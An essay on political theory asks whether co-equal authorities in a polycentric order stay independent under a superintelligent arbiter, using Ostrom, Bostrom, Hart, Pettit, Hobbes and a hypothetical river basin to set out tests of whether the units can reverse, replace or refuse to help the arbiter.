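# Whether co-equal authorities can survive a superintelligent arbiter

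## Polycentric order and the single arbiter

Polycentric order is rule by many authorities, each with limited powers and none in command of the rest. The standard example is an American city region, where a household may answer to a city, a county, a school district, a water district and a state at the same time. The opposite of polycentric order is monocentric order, in which one office or body has the final power to determine, enforce and alter the law. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether polycentric order can last or whether one authority always turns out to have power over the others.

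Artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best human experts in practically every field, adds a new case to this debate. Authorities that share territory and people have disputes, and a superintelligent system would be an obvious candidate to settle them because it would be faster and better informed than a court and have no local ties. If the authorities keep their separate powers but take every dispute to the same system, are they still co-equal, or does the system rule them?

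### Two ways to organize a task

The term "polycentric" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who wanted to know how science works without anyone in charge. In *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), he wrote that most people who work separately on parts of the same task do not coordinate at all. Women shelling peas together produce the sum of what each of them shells, and a chess team's result is the sum of its separate games. Scientists also work separately, but nobody assigns their problems, and each of them chooses the next one based on what the others have found.

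In *Polycentricity*, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom (1972) put Polanyi's contrast in schematic form. In a directed order, a superior, A, commands subordinates such as B1, B2 and B3, and in the extreme case can order B2 to destroy B3. In a polycentric order, the parts act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules.

Polanyi's case against directing science from the centre was largely about knowledge. He warned that a single authority over the group would reduce its joint effectiveness to that of the person in charge. *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) quotes the passage at length. Ostrom made a similar point about government in 1972. Central decision-makers get overloaded, subordinates tell them what they want to hear, and control slips, "unless ultimate authority is exercised by an Omniscient Observer" whom everyone perfectly obeys. Ostrom meant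 that exception to mock planners, but it is less far-fetched now. Although a superintelligence would not be omniscient, it would weaken any defence of polycentric order that rests only on the centre's ignorance.

Polanyi, who coined the term "polycentric," applied the idea to markets and to judges, who decide independently under common rules of procedure. He did not extend it further. On Ostrom's reading, he assumed that some oligarchy would always hold the ultimate authority of government and would use it to protect everyone else's independence.

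### A metropolis without a centre

Ostrom had already used the word in print when he discovered Polanyi's book, as he recalled in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991). He studied city government, where reformers in the 1950s said American city regions had "too many governments and not enough government". They wanted to merge the governments into larger units, ideally with one dominant centre, a scheme nicknamed Gargantua.

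Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that the supposed mess might be a working system that nobody had studied properly. They called a political system polycentric if it has many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. To function as a system, the centres must also take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and joint ventures with each other, and have some way to resolve their conflicts. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren left it as an empirical question whether a given city region does all this.

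In the 1961 version of that definition, the authorities turn to "central mechanisms" to resolve conflicts. The reprint thirty years later changed "central" to "mediating", and in another chapter of the same book Ostrom explicitly corrected the original, writing that conflict resolution need not depend on central mechanisms because noncentral ones also exist. A superintelligent arbiter is clearly a central mechanism, so it matters a good deal which wording was right.

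The paper's evidence came from Los Angeles. Under an arrangement that began when Lakewood incorporated in 1954, new cities bought services from the county or other suppliers instead of producing their own. The county even sold policing by the unit, charging a stated price for one patrol car on continuous duty and its support services. This let a town stay small and self-governing without running a police force.

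Water was harder because several suppliers pumped from the same underground basins, so what one took another lost. They took their disputes to the state courts. Ostrom and his co-authors thought this reliance on judges was a way to avoid control by "a superior decision maker". A judge takes one case at a time, and the parties mostly define the issues, which limits what the judge can decide. The local authorities chose judges for that reason, yet Ostrom and his co-authors also report that the courts' decisions came to supply many of the region's basic policies on water administration.

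Los Angeles built the first big aqueduct on its own initiative and made neighbouring areas join the city if they wanted the water. It could take away their independence without a court or constitution because it controlled something they all needed. The policy provoked so much opposition that later projects had to rest on consent, and the cities negotiated over Colorado River water on the neutral ground of a league of cities. The three authors concluded from such episodes that conflict tends to centralize decision-making. Local officials who want to keep their autonomy therefore have a reason to settle disputes among themselves before a higher authority does it for them.

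Elinor Ostrom and colleagues tested part of the case for polycentric order by comparing small police departments with large ones in several American cities, then checking the results against a survey of residents in 109 cities. Aligica and Tarko report that places with a mix of small, medium and large departments generally did better than places with only one or two large ones. This is decent evidence against the charge that polycentric order is chaotic, but much weaker evidence about disputes between authorities, because all of those departments were subject to state law and state courts.

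### Why shared rules belong in the definition

In 1972 Ostrom conceded that the earlier paper had "seriously neglected" the general system of rules under which the many authorities act. He and his co-authors had thought of governments as suppliers of services and had overlooked who makes the rules for those suppliers and who enforces them.

The reformers did not need law between authorities, because merging every local authority into one metropolitan government would let its chief give orders to the departments. Authorities that stay separate need rules that bind them all and a way to apply those rules to bodies that do not take orders.

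Ostrom's corrected definitions are therefore based on law. A monocentric system vests the powers of "determining, enforcing and altering legal relationships" in a single office or decision structure, which has an ultimate monopoly over legitimate coercion. A polycentric system gives many officials and bodies limited and relatively autonomous shares of those powers, and none has a monopoly. Ostrom acknowledged that power is still unequal in such a system, since some people in any political order must be able to impose sanctions on others, but those who rule must also be subject to rules.

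A polycentric order needs shared rules as well as mutual adjustment. Two opposing armies also adjust to each other's moves, but that is not a form of government. Mutual adjustment becomes an order when each party can tell what the others may lawfully do. Traders need to know who owns what before they can bargain, and a town needs to know whether the water district may cut its supply before it can plan for a dry summer. Some of the shared rules are meta-rules, which set out who may make, apply and change other rules. A constitution consists largely of meta-rules.

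Ostrom wrote that laws are "never self-generating, self-determining nor self-enforcing". Two authorities with overlapping powers will eventually read the same rule differently, each in good faith. If nothing settles the disagreement, neither can use the rule to predict what the other will do, and they are left as if there were no rule. He therefore counted arrangements for resolving conflicts among the conditions for a polycentric system to perform well. The need to settle disputes does not imply that one body must settle them all.

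Definitions of polycentric order differ on whether it can include a single arbiter. In the *Introduction* to a symposium on the subject, Christopher Coyne writes that a monocentric order, unlike a polycentric one, relies on centralized conflict resolution. Under that definition, a single arbiter would end polycentric order whatever its effect on the other authorities. Ostrom's version is more useful. He held that a mostly polycentric system can contain monocentric elements, so long as no single set of decision-makers gains dominance over all the structures in which people make decisions. A single arbiter is then compatible with polycentric order until it dominates, which depends on what it can do and what the other authorities can do about it.

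### The singleton

The second idea, the singleton, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

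Bostrom's term "singleton" covers more than dictatorship. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spreads to everyone and gives each person reason to keep it, provided that the code coordinates behaviour tightly enough. The term is therefore not equivalent to Ostrom's "monocentric order", because a world in which everyone kept such a code might be a singleton without having a single office at the top. Conversely, a machine that settles quarrels in only one valley is not a singleton, even if it dominates that valley completely. It starts to look like one if the same system settles quarrels everywhere and nobody can replace it.

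Bostrom also thought a singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals. A singleton run by a superintelligence might be "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants", a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guarantees security and otherwise leaves people alone. It might even cultivate diversity.

If a superintelligent arbiter had power over the governments of Los Angeles, there could be as many of them as before, with their own elections, budgets and contracts for patrol cars. The towns would compete and cooperate just as the 1961 paper described. The difference would be the arbiter's power, which might go unused for decades. One of the powers on Bostrom's list, the allocation of territory, is uncomfortably close to what an arbiter does when it decides which authority governs what.

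Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and saw advantages in one. It could stop arms races and other destructive competition that independent powers may be unable to stop by themselves. But if it went wrong, everyone would be affected, and it would be harder to correct. When one state among many goes wrong, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers at home can point to a neighbour that does better. None of these checks would exist under a singleton, and with good enough surveillance a bad one might last forever.

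### Four authorities in one river basin

Suppose a river basin has two towns, one upstream and one downstream. A river authority manages the basin's water, and a health cooperative with members in both towns runs a clinic in the downstream one. None of these four bodies can give orders to the others, and all have signed a common charter that sets out their powers. They agree to send their disputes to a superintelligent arbiter, which has three jobs.

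The first is to settle jurisdiction. Suppose that during a drought the river authority orders every user in the basin to cut back by a third. The downstream town, which owns the pipes, wants to spare the clinic and cut the swimming pool. The cooperative points out that under the charter it alone decides what its patients need. All three have genuine powers that affect the clinic's water, so the arbiter has to say who controls it while the drought lasts.

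Its second job is to enforce agreements. The towns have promised to split the cost of a flood wall. The downstream town builds it, but the upstream town, which was never at risk of flooding, refuses to pay its half. Nobody disputes what the agreement means or whether the towns had the power to make it, so the only question is how to collect from a town that has no authority above it.

The third job is to interpret the meta-rules. Suppose the charter lets the river authority make rules for "basin safety". The authority bans a crop whose fertilizer is washing into the river, and the towns object that farming is their business. The arbiter must decide whether dirty water is a safety matter or the drafters meant only floods. The drought ruling could lapse with the drought, but a ruling on "basin safety" would fix how far the river authority's power reaches in every later case, including those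 nobody has thought of yet.

In practice, these jobs overlap. To decide about the tap, the arbiter may have to interpret the charter, and people will cite its reasons in the next dispute. Rulings also affect people who took no part in the case. If the clinic gets more water, some farmer upstream gets less. The legal theorist Lon Fuller also called such interconnected problems polycentric. As Aligica and Tarko recount, he argued that when problems are too interconnected, judges should leave them to markets or politics, because no court can foresee all the effects of its ruling. A superintelligent arbiter might foresee many more of them. That is a reason to give it the hard cases, but it also means the arbiter would end up deciding many of them.

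The worry is that the arbiter's three jobs would fit Ostrom's definition of a monocentric system. The arbiter would determine who decides about the clinic and enforce the agreement on the flood wall. If a broad reading of "basin safety" amounts to a change in the charter, it would also alter the law, though officially it only interprets it. Ostrom remarked in 1972 that nobody had yet conceived of a system of government in which "a specialized enforcer" could enforce the constitution, and the four authorities would be proposing to build such a system.

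Can authorities stay co-equal under a superintelligent arbiter that works as intended and does not seek power? One answer is that they cannot, because whoever has the final say over what each authority may do rules them all, whatever its title. The opposite answer follows Vincent Ostrom, who wrote about human governments and argued against Thomas Hobbes that constitutions and courts can bind them without a sovereign above them. On that view, the arbiter can be one more office with a limited job.

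## What would make an arbiter a ruler

A hidden apex is a body that in fact rules the units of a polycentric order although their constitution calls them co-equal. In the river basin, those units are the two towns, the river authority and the health cooperative. Two people could agree on everything the arbiter does there and still disagree about whether it rules. One might point out that nobody can appeal its decisions, and the other that it passes no laws. To settle this, they need to know what "in fact rules" means. It must mean more than making final decisions, since every referee would then be a ruler, but it needn't involve giving orders every day, because a secure ruler may seldom need to.

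### The umpire and the commissioner

A ruling is final if nobody can appeal it. The legal philosopher Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, used a game to explain how much power finality gives. At first the players keep score themselves and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose word is final. From then on "the score is what the scorer says it is", meaning that a player's own count no longer affects the result. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the scorer can't make a mistake because the only scoring rule is that the scorer decides.

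A game of cricket can turn into "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Players tolerate an occasional bad call, but if the scorer repeatedly ignores the scoring rule, either they stop accepting the rulings or they are no longer playing cricket. The scorer's power has a limit even when rulings can't be appealed, because the players know the rule too.

Hart thought courts had far more power than scorers, because later courts treat earlier decisions as law. A court can narrow an earlier rule by finding an exception to it, or widen the rule by dropping a restriction. The legislature can overturn the result, but the courts then interpret the new statute as well. Sometimes a court must settle a doubt about the basic rules that give it authority, even though existing law doesn't clearly entitle it to do so. If the country accepts the answer, people later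 say the court had the power all along. "Here all that succeeds is success," Hart wrote. An arbiter whose only power at first is that its decisions are final could gain more in the same way, by answering questions that nobody authorized it to answer.

Zelinsky (2010), in *The Justice as Commissioner*, drew a similar line within baseball, arguing that Supreme Court justices are more like the Commissioner of Major League Baseball than the umpires to whom American lawyers like to compare them. An umpire applies other people's rules, while the Commissioner guides how umpires read those rules and may act in "the best interests of Baseball". That phrase is vague enough that the first commissioner, Kenesaw Mountain Landis, could ban eight players for life in 1921.

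Even an umpire's finality has limits. In 1983 George Brett of the Kansas City Royals hit a home run that put his team ahead of the New York Yankees in the ninth inning, but the umpires called him out for having too much pine tar on his bat. The Royals appealed to the league president, who reversed the call and ordered the teams to finish the game. The club owners had similar power over the commissioner. Landis could void rules they passed, but after his death they amended their agreement and took that power away from the office. An authority is supreme, rather than just final, if it can overturn others' decisions or take away their powers and nobody above it can do the same to it.

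### Sovereignty in pieces

The law may also give supreme authority to one body while another has the power in practice. Salter's *Sovereignty as exchange of political property rights* (2015) builds a theory on this difference. It treats the powers of government as a kind of property that several owners can hold in shares. His *Political Property Rights and Entangled Political Economy* (2018) says that each such right gives its holder a share of decision-making power in a specific context. Taxation might belong to one body and the enforcement of contracts to another. A body is sovereign over a right if it enforces that right without depending on a third party.

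Salter takes an example from the economist Roger Congleton. A king with unlimited power to tax would like to promise low taxes so that his subjects produce more. They don't believe him because they know he could break the promise after the harvest. If he gives a council a veto over taxes, his subjects can safely produce more, and output grows enough that he earns more from a smaller share of it. The king and the council both gain from keeping this bargain, so they don't need a higher court to enforce it.

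One country can therefore have several sovereigns. Louis XIV was sovereign over worldly matters in France, but not over the Church. Spiritual authority legally belonged to the Pope alone, but Salter argues that in practice the French bishops exercised it with the king's assent. He thinks most modern states also contain several sovereigns, and that polycentric order and sovereignty are therefore compatible.

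This is less encouraging for the river basin once the arbiter starts enforcing agreements. If the arbiter collects the upstream town's half of the cost of the flood wall, the downstream town's right to that money depends on a third party. By Salter's definition, the arbiter, not the town, is then sovereign over that right. Salter likewise treats a weak state under a strong one as not sovereign, because the stronger state can enforce or cancel its rights.

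Sovereignty is divisible, so holding one part of it doesn't make the arbiter ruler of the whole basin. The cooperative might still be sovereign over the treatment of its patients. But the power to settle jurisdiction is unusual, because whoever holds it decides how far every other power extends. Salter also suggests, as a rough check, that a government is a single sovereign if one can reasonably model it as having a single scale of preferences. He thinks the United States fails this check and Singapore may pass. A single AI system would presumably pass more easily than any government.

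### The doorkeeper

An arbiter may also have power that it never uses. The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to a republican tradition, going back to Rome, in which unused power can still make people unfree. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) starts from Isaiah Berlin's picture of a free choice as a set of doors that must all be open, including the ones the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if the doors stay open for years, people go through them only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control.

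Domination means being subject to another's unchecked capacity to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it. Roman republicans held that a slave with a kindly master was still a slave. Pettit gives the modern example of an employee whose boss can fire people at will. Even if the boss is generous and would rather not have that power, the employee still depends on the boss's goodwill.

A well-intentioned arbiter could be in the kindly master's position. Suppose it has ruled for the clinic in every drought, but it could just as easily have ruled the other way and nobody could have done anything about it. Then the clinic has had its water only because the arbiter allowed it. Pettit writes mainly about individuals, but he also thinks peoples should be free from domination by one another and by multinational bodies, so it is reasonable to apply the idea to towns.

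He treats domination as a matter of degree. It depends on how far the stronger party can interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger", whether its advantage is lasting or a passing opportunity, and even how congenial it finds intrusion. The last factor supports the arbiter's defenders, since a system with a deep aversion to overstepping the charter would dominate the towns less than an indifferent one. But if that aversion were the towns' only protection, they would still depend on its never changing. The problem presumably gets worse when the arbiter is also far more capable than anyone it judges.

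Pettit accepts the need for strong institutions. But a state that can protect its citizens from each other can also dominate them, so he wants the citizens to control it. Checks and balances and entrenched rights limit what officials can do. A free press, public information and access to the courts let people challenge them, and elections let people choose them. For judges and other specialists, Pettit prefers appointment under public scrutiny, because elections would tempt them to please factions. Someone who loses under such a system should be able to attribute the loss to tough luck, not to a will that is hostile or indifferent to their interests.

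The authorities must also share control of the arbiter equally. If any three of the basin's authorities could dictate its rulings, the towns and the river authority could vote themselves the clinic's water, and the cooperative would be ruled by those three instead of by the arbiter. Under Pettit's rule for states, nobody may use the power to amend the system as a way to put one group above the rest.

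### Answers that come too cheaply

Either side could win the argument about the arbiter by choosing a suitable definition, without learning anything about the arbiter. All of Bostrom's singletons, including the moral code, can solve global coordination problems. A polycentric order with worldwide rules that worked really well would therefore be a singleton, even if it had no arbiter. If "singleton" meant "ruler", co-equal authorities could avoid having a ruler only by failing to cooperate. Bostrom wanted a broad term for comparing possible futures, and "singleton" works for that, but we can't use it to determine whether anyone in the basin has a ruler.

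Ostrom's definition of a monocentric system makes it too easy to conclude that an arbiter is not a ruler. The definition includes the power to alter the law, which an arbiter that only interprets and enforces the charter seems to lack. Under this definition, the order would remain polycentric however much the arbiter decides.

An arbiter that only interprets the charter may still make law, and the vaguer the charter, the more law it makes. Bishop Hoadly, in a passage that Hart quotes, held that anyone with absolute authority to interpret the law is the "lawgiver to all intents and purposes". Hart thought this went too far, because most rules have a core of settled meaning that a judge is not free to ignore, and the judge has to choose only in doubtful cases outside it. The charter's clause on "basin safety" clearly covers floods, but it is doubtful whether it covers fertilizer in the river.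 If the arbiter lets the river authority ban a crop because of its fertilizer, it makes new law where the charter was unclear. If it let the authority set school hours in the name of basin safety, it would be altering the charter outright.

Salter's definition guarantees that there will always be a sovereign somewhere. He anticipated the complaint that this makes the concept useless, and replied that it makes scholars find out who actually holds which power. That's a fair reply, but the definition still gives no way to tell when one holder has come to dominate the others.

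The dispute is partly about the meaning of "ruler". But whether the downstream town can ignore a ruling and keep its water is a question of fact, and people who define "ruler" differently can still agree on the answer. It is best to ask several questions of that kind before deciding whether to call the arbiter a ruler.

### Four tests

German lawyers call the power to judge one's own jurisdiction Kompetenz-Kompetenz. A limit on an arbiter's authority does little if the arbiter alone decides where the limit lies. In Hart's account, courts gained power by answering questions about the basis of their own authority, and an arbiter that judges its own jurisdiction could do the same.

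*Can the units refuse or reverse a ruling and still do the jobs they exist to do?* This is Pettit's question about the doorkeeper, asked about the units' power instead of the arbiter's. A town can't really refuse a ruling if refusing would leave it without water for the summer. But if every unit could ignore every ruling without consequence, the arbiter would only be giving advice. The units' power to reverse a ruling together, through an appeal or by amending the charter, therefore matters more than each unit's power to refuse alone.

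*Can the units replace the arbiter without its consent?* Bostrom lists the ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy among a singleton's powers, and an arbiter that can block its own dismissal has a local version of that power. The units also need a workable replacement, because a right to dismiss the arbiter is of little use if no other system can interpret the basin's water records.

For Salter, a body is sovereign if it can enforce its own decisions. An arbiter that relies on the towns' engineers and treasurers to enforce its rulings has to keep enough of them willing to help. This protects the towns as a group better than it protects any one of them, because three towns may be happy to help against the fourth.

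By these tests, an arbiter is a hidden apex if it decides the limits of its own jurisdiction and the units have no workable way to refuse or reverse its rulings, replace it, or withhold help it needs. If another body decides those limits, that body is the one to examine. If the units have even one workable way to check the arbiter, they can correct it, though perhaps slowly and with hardship. Some cases will be borderline, mostly because people can disagree about how much hardship is bearable.

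| | Judges its own jurisdiction? | Can the parties refuse or reverse a ruling? | Can they replace it without its consent? | Needs their help to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball umpire | No, the league sets it | Sometimes, by appeal to the league | Yes, through the league | Yes, from the clubs and the league |
| Arbitrator chosen by contract | At first, but a court can usually review it | Only on narrow grounds, in court | Usually, if both sides agree | Needs the courts if the loser won't pay |
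| International Court of Justice | Yes, in cases before it | No appeal, but states can and do refuse | Only gradually, through elections | Yes |
| Arbiter in the river basin | Yes, unless the charter provides otherwise | Depends on the charter and the pipes | Depends on the charter | Depends on who controls the pipes and money |

A company that loses in contract arbitration often has less chance of overturning the award than it would have of overturning an ordinary court judgment. Nobody thinks the arbitrator rules the two companies, though, because the arbitrator's power comes from their contract and from courts that can set the award aside. The four authorities in the basin have no court that can set aside their arbiter's decisions.

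The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, shows why the first test isn't enough. Its Statute lets it settle disputes about its own jurisdiction and makes its judgments final. But it can hear a case only if the states have consented in some form, and it can't enforce a judgment against a state that won't comply. The UN Charter allows the winner to turn to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. When the Court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the United States did not comply and vetoed a resolution calling on it to do so. As Salter notes, no organization above the states can enforce its will on all of them. A small state without a veto would find it harder to refuse, so the Court may have more power over some parties than others.

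For the river basin, the answer depends on details that the charter's drafters might have thought minor, such as how the charter can be amended. If an amendment needs all four signatures and the river authority has won its case on "basin safety", it has little reason to sign an amendment that reverses the ruling. Almost every ruling has a winner who could block an amendment, so a rule meant to protect each unit would make the arbiter's decisions nearly impossible to reverse.

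Suppose instead that three of the four can overturn a ruling, as long as they don't take away any unit's basic powers under the charter. The same majority can switch to another arbiter, and a separate panel decides whether the vote was valid. The towns' own staff work the valves and hold the money. This arbiter might settle every dispute in the basin for a century without being a hidden apex.

The same system would become a hidden apex if it controlled the valves and a deposit from each authority, the unanimity rule were restored, and it could decide whether a vote to dismiss it was valid. It would then judge its own jurisdiction, and the four authorities could no longer overrule it, remove it or withhold anything it needs. This would be true even if its intelligence, intentions and rulings stayed the same and the charter still called the authorities co-equal.

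## The argument that someone must have the last word

Under the safer version of the basin's charter, three of the four authorities can overturn a ruling or switch to another arbiter, and a separate panel decides whether their vote was valid. A follower of Thomas Hobbes would object that this only changes who rules the basin. If three authorities can overrule the arbiter, they rule it, unless the panel can throw out their vote, in which case the panel does. On this view, whoever has the last word is sovereign, and somebody must have it however many checks the drafters add.

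### Hobbes's chain of judges

Hobbes wrote in the aftermath of the English Civil War and wanted to know why governments fall apart from within. In *Part II* of *Leviathan* (1651), he listed the beliefs he blamed and compared them to diseases of the body. One was the belief that a sovereign is subject to the law. Anyone who puts the laws above the sovereign, he argued, also puts a judge above him, with a power to punish him. That judge is then the real sovereign. But if sovereigns are subject to the law, so is the new one, who needs a third to punish him, "and so continually without end". The argument has five steps:

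1. A law limits a ruler only if somebody else can judge whether the ruler has broken it, and can punish the breach.
2. Anybody who can judge and punish the ruler is the ruler's superior.
3. If the law limits that superior too, there must be a further superior, for the same reason.
4. The chain can't go on for ever.
5. So there is one supreme judge whom no law limits.

Hobbes argued in an earlier chapter of *Part II* that a ruler can't bind himself by promising to obey the law, because whoever can repeal laws can repeal the inconvenient ones, and "he is free, that can be free when he will". Salter's king had the same problem when his subjects didn't believe his promise of low taxes.

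Letting each person decide whether the government has overstepped its limits doesn't help either, because people will disagree and may fight about it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. They could refer the question to a further authority, but that authority is either an absolute sovereign or has limits of its own, in which case people face the same question about those limits.

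Hobbes also refused to split the sovereign's powers between several bodies. "Powers divided mutually destroy each other," he wrote. One of his examples was a Church that claims authority only over spiritual matters. He thought the power to declare what is a sin is in effect a power to declare what is law, so every subject ends up with two masters. Similarly, the health cooperative claims only to decide what its patients need, but in a drought that is also a claim on the river's water. Hobbes would probably have objected to the basin's whole arrangement, since he compared the many corporations inside a state to "wormes in the entrayles of a naturall man".

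Hobbes thought even a single limit on sovereign power was dangerous. The Athenians once made it a capital crime to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. Solon, who wanted to propose this, had to pretend to be mad and put the proposal in verse. Hobbes told the story to show that such limits force a state into damage or trickery, but it could equally show that a state can live with them.

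This argument doesn't assume that anyone is wicked. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995) that perfectly good people would still disagree about facts and about what is right, and would need some way to settle their disagreements. The argument therefore still applies when the arbiter is well-intentioned, and such an arbiter would even be an attractive candidate for Hobbes's supreme judge.

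### The absolute interpreter

Bishop Benjamin Hoadly's remark about interpreters, which Hart thought went too far, comes from *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a sermon he preached to the king in 1717. In it Hoadly, who was Bishop of Bangor, attacked churchmen who claimed authority over other people's consciences. He said that Christ gave his law once and has never intervened since to correct those who interpret it. If believers must accept whatever certain men say the law means, they live in those men's kingdom and not in Christ's. Hoadly added that this is so "whether They happen to agree with Him, or to differ from Him", so even an interpreter who gets everything right is still a ruler.

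Hobbes had noticed the same danger 66 years earlier. He wrote that a crafty interpreter can give the law a meaning its maker never intended, "by which means the Interpreter becomes the Legislator". To prevent this, Hobbes would let only the sovereign appoint interpreters, while Hoadly rejected any absolute interpreter in religion.

Hoadly made an exception for ordinary government, and that exception matters more for the basin than his famous line does. Human lawmakers often leave interpretation to others, but they are still there to see what the interpreters do and can "resume the Interpretation into their own Hands". They therefore remain the lawgivers, as long as they really can step in and will when necessary.

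The four authorities that signed the charter still exist and can read the arbiter's rulings. If three of them can correct its reading of "basin safety", they are the lawgivers by Hoadly's test. If a correction needs all four signatures, the winner of each case can block it, which leaves the signatories about as absent from disputes over their charter as Hoadly thought Christ was from the Church's disputes.

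William Law, one of his opponents, replied in *Defence of Church Principles* that the same reasoning would abolish the authority of parents, masters and princes, none of which is absolute. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all interpreters rule, but it is less effective when nobody can correct the interpreter.

### Who decides in an emergency

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, by which he meant an extreme emergency. Lawmakers write laws for normal times and can't list every possible emergency or say how to handle each one. Somebody must therefore decide when an emergency exists and which laws to suspend. Schmitt thought that person is above the law even in normal times, although nobody has reason to notice it then.

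Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let Germany's president take emergency measures. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Schmitt argued that the president should also protect the constitution, because the whole people elected him and he stood above the parties. He thought a court was unsuitable because judges who decide what a disputed clause means are making political decisions while pretending to apply the law.

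Hans Kelsen, who had helped draft Austria's constitution and served on its constitutional court, replied the same year in *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He argued that a constitution needs protection mainly from the people with the power to break it, including the president. Making the president its guardian would make him the judge of his own case. Kelsen admitted that constitutional judges make political choices, but he thought every judge does so to some degree. He also warned drafters against vague words such as "justice", which give the court too much power, and he would have wanted the clause on "basin safety" rewritten for that reason.

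Both guardians failed within two years. In February 1933 President Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend civil liberties for Hitler's government, which strongly supported Kelsen's view of presidents. In May the Austrian government disabled Kelsen's old court by emergency decree. Even if a court is the right guardian in principle, it can still have no way to make a government with police and soldiers obey it.

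Schmitt's definition also makes several decisions sound like one: whether the drought is an emergency, what measures to take, and when the emergency is over. The charter could let the river authority declare the emergency, the towns choose the measures, and any two authorities end it. Then no single authority decides on the exception in Schmitt's sense, though the arrangement might be too slow in a flash flood.

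### Every dispute and all disputes

Hobbes concluded that there is one supreme judge, but his earlier steps don't establish this. Even if he is right that every dispute must end with a judge whose decision nobody can appeal, different disputes could end with different judges. In the basin, arguments about treatment could end with a medical board, the quarrel over the flood wall with a commercial tribunal, and doubts about the charter with a vote of the four authorities.

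Logicians call the mistake a quantifier shift. Every tap gets its water from some source, but it doesn't follow that one source feeds them all.

A defender of Hobbes could answer with the example of the clinic's water supply. The medical board rules that the clinic needs its full supply. A water tribunal, whose authority is equally final in its own field, rules that every user must cut back by a third. Each is right about its own subject, but the clinic can't obey both. Hobbes made the same complaint about Church and state, and it is a good one. Several final judges can coexist only if there is some way to decide which of them hears which case.

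But which body should hear a case is one more kind of dispute, and its judge needn't take over the others. Suppose a panel may only classify a case as medical or hydrological, and must then send it to the right body. The panel can't decide how much water the clinic gets or open cases on its own initiative. It still has real power, because if the medical board is known to always side with patients, classifying a case as medical more or less decides it. The panel is therefore worth watching, but it has far less power than a ruler of the basin would.

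### Checks that run in a circle

Hobbes's five steps leave out the possibility that authority runs in a loop, with each body checked by another and none at the top. The basin has a finite number of bodies, so the endless chain that worried Hobbes is impossible. Anyone who follows the chain upward must eventually reach either a body that answers to no other or one they have already passed.

He left it out because he thought control worked like height. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, Ann must be taller than Carol, so people in a circle cannot each be taller than the next. Hobbes reasoned about Parliament in the same way. Anyone with a right to dissolve it, he wrote, has a right to control it and so "to controule their controulings".

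Control doesn't always carry over like that. Suppose the towns appoint the members of a review panel for fixed terms, the panel can strike down the river authority's rules, and the river authority audits the towns' water accounts. The towns can't use the panel to rewrite a rule they dislike, because they have no say over its members until the terms end. The river authority can expose a town that falsifies its accounts, but it has no power over the panel. Each body has only limited power over the next, so none of them can control the whole circle.

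Each body in a loop can free itself only if the others let it. Hobbes could reply that such a body still ends up controlling itself, and that nobody can bind himself. But he wrote that someone "bound to himselfe onely" is not bound, and a body in a loop is also bound to the others.

Loops have two serious weaknesses. The bodies may conspire, which removes the checks, or they may block each other until nothing gets done. Hobbes feared the second outcome in governments where an assembly raised the money, one man commanded the army, and laws needed the consent of both and of a third body. He called this three factions instead of a government, and said it would be like a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side, if that man had also had a third growing out of the other side.

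Hobbes's own historical example gives mixed evidence on whether loops last. He blamed Rome's civil wars on neither the Senate nor the people claiming the whole power, yet the Roman Republic lasted for more than four centuries, longer than most monarchies. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that complex systems such as the American one may escape Hobbes's dilemma if they are "determinately rule-governed", which roughly means that the rules settle who decides what, so nobody above the system has to. Vincent Ostrom's alternative to Hobbes also relies on checks among many authorities.

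### Law without a commander

Hart disputed the first of Hobbes's steps, the claim that a law limits a ruler only if somebody else can punish the ruler for breaking it. In *Sovereign and Subject* (1961), another chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argued against the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who held that wherever there is law, there is a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Austin and Hobbes thought a sovereign with legal limits was as incoherent as a square circle.

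Hart imagined a king called Rex whose people accept his word as law, except that no law of his is valid if it allows imprisonment without trial. If Rex issues such a law anyway, the courts treat it as void, even though nobody ranks above him to punish him. Hart says Rex has failed to make a law, not broken one. The limit takes away a power instead of imposing a duty, so it needs no higher commander. If the river authority ordered the schools to open at six, the head teachers could ignore the order in the same way, and nobody would have to punish the river authority.

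A supreme authority's power can also be limited. Rex can be the highest lawmaker, able to repeal anyone else's laws, and still be unable to lock people up without trial.

Austin thought that in countries like the United States, where the constitution limits the legislature, the true sovereign is the electorate. Hart pointed out that if nearly everyone can vote, this amounts to saying that most of the people habitually obey themselves. A crowd also counts as an electorate only under rules about who may vote and how. Even an amendment cannot remove some limits. The American constitution, for example, provides that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

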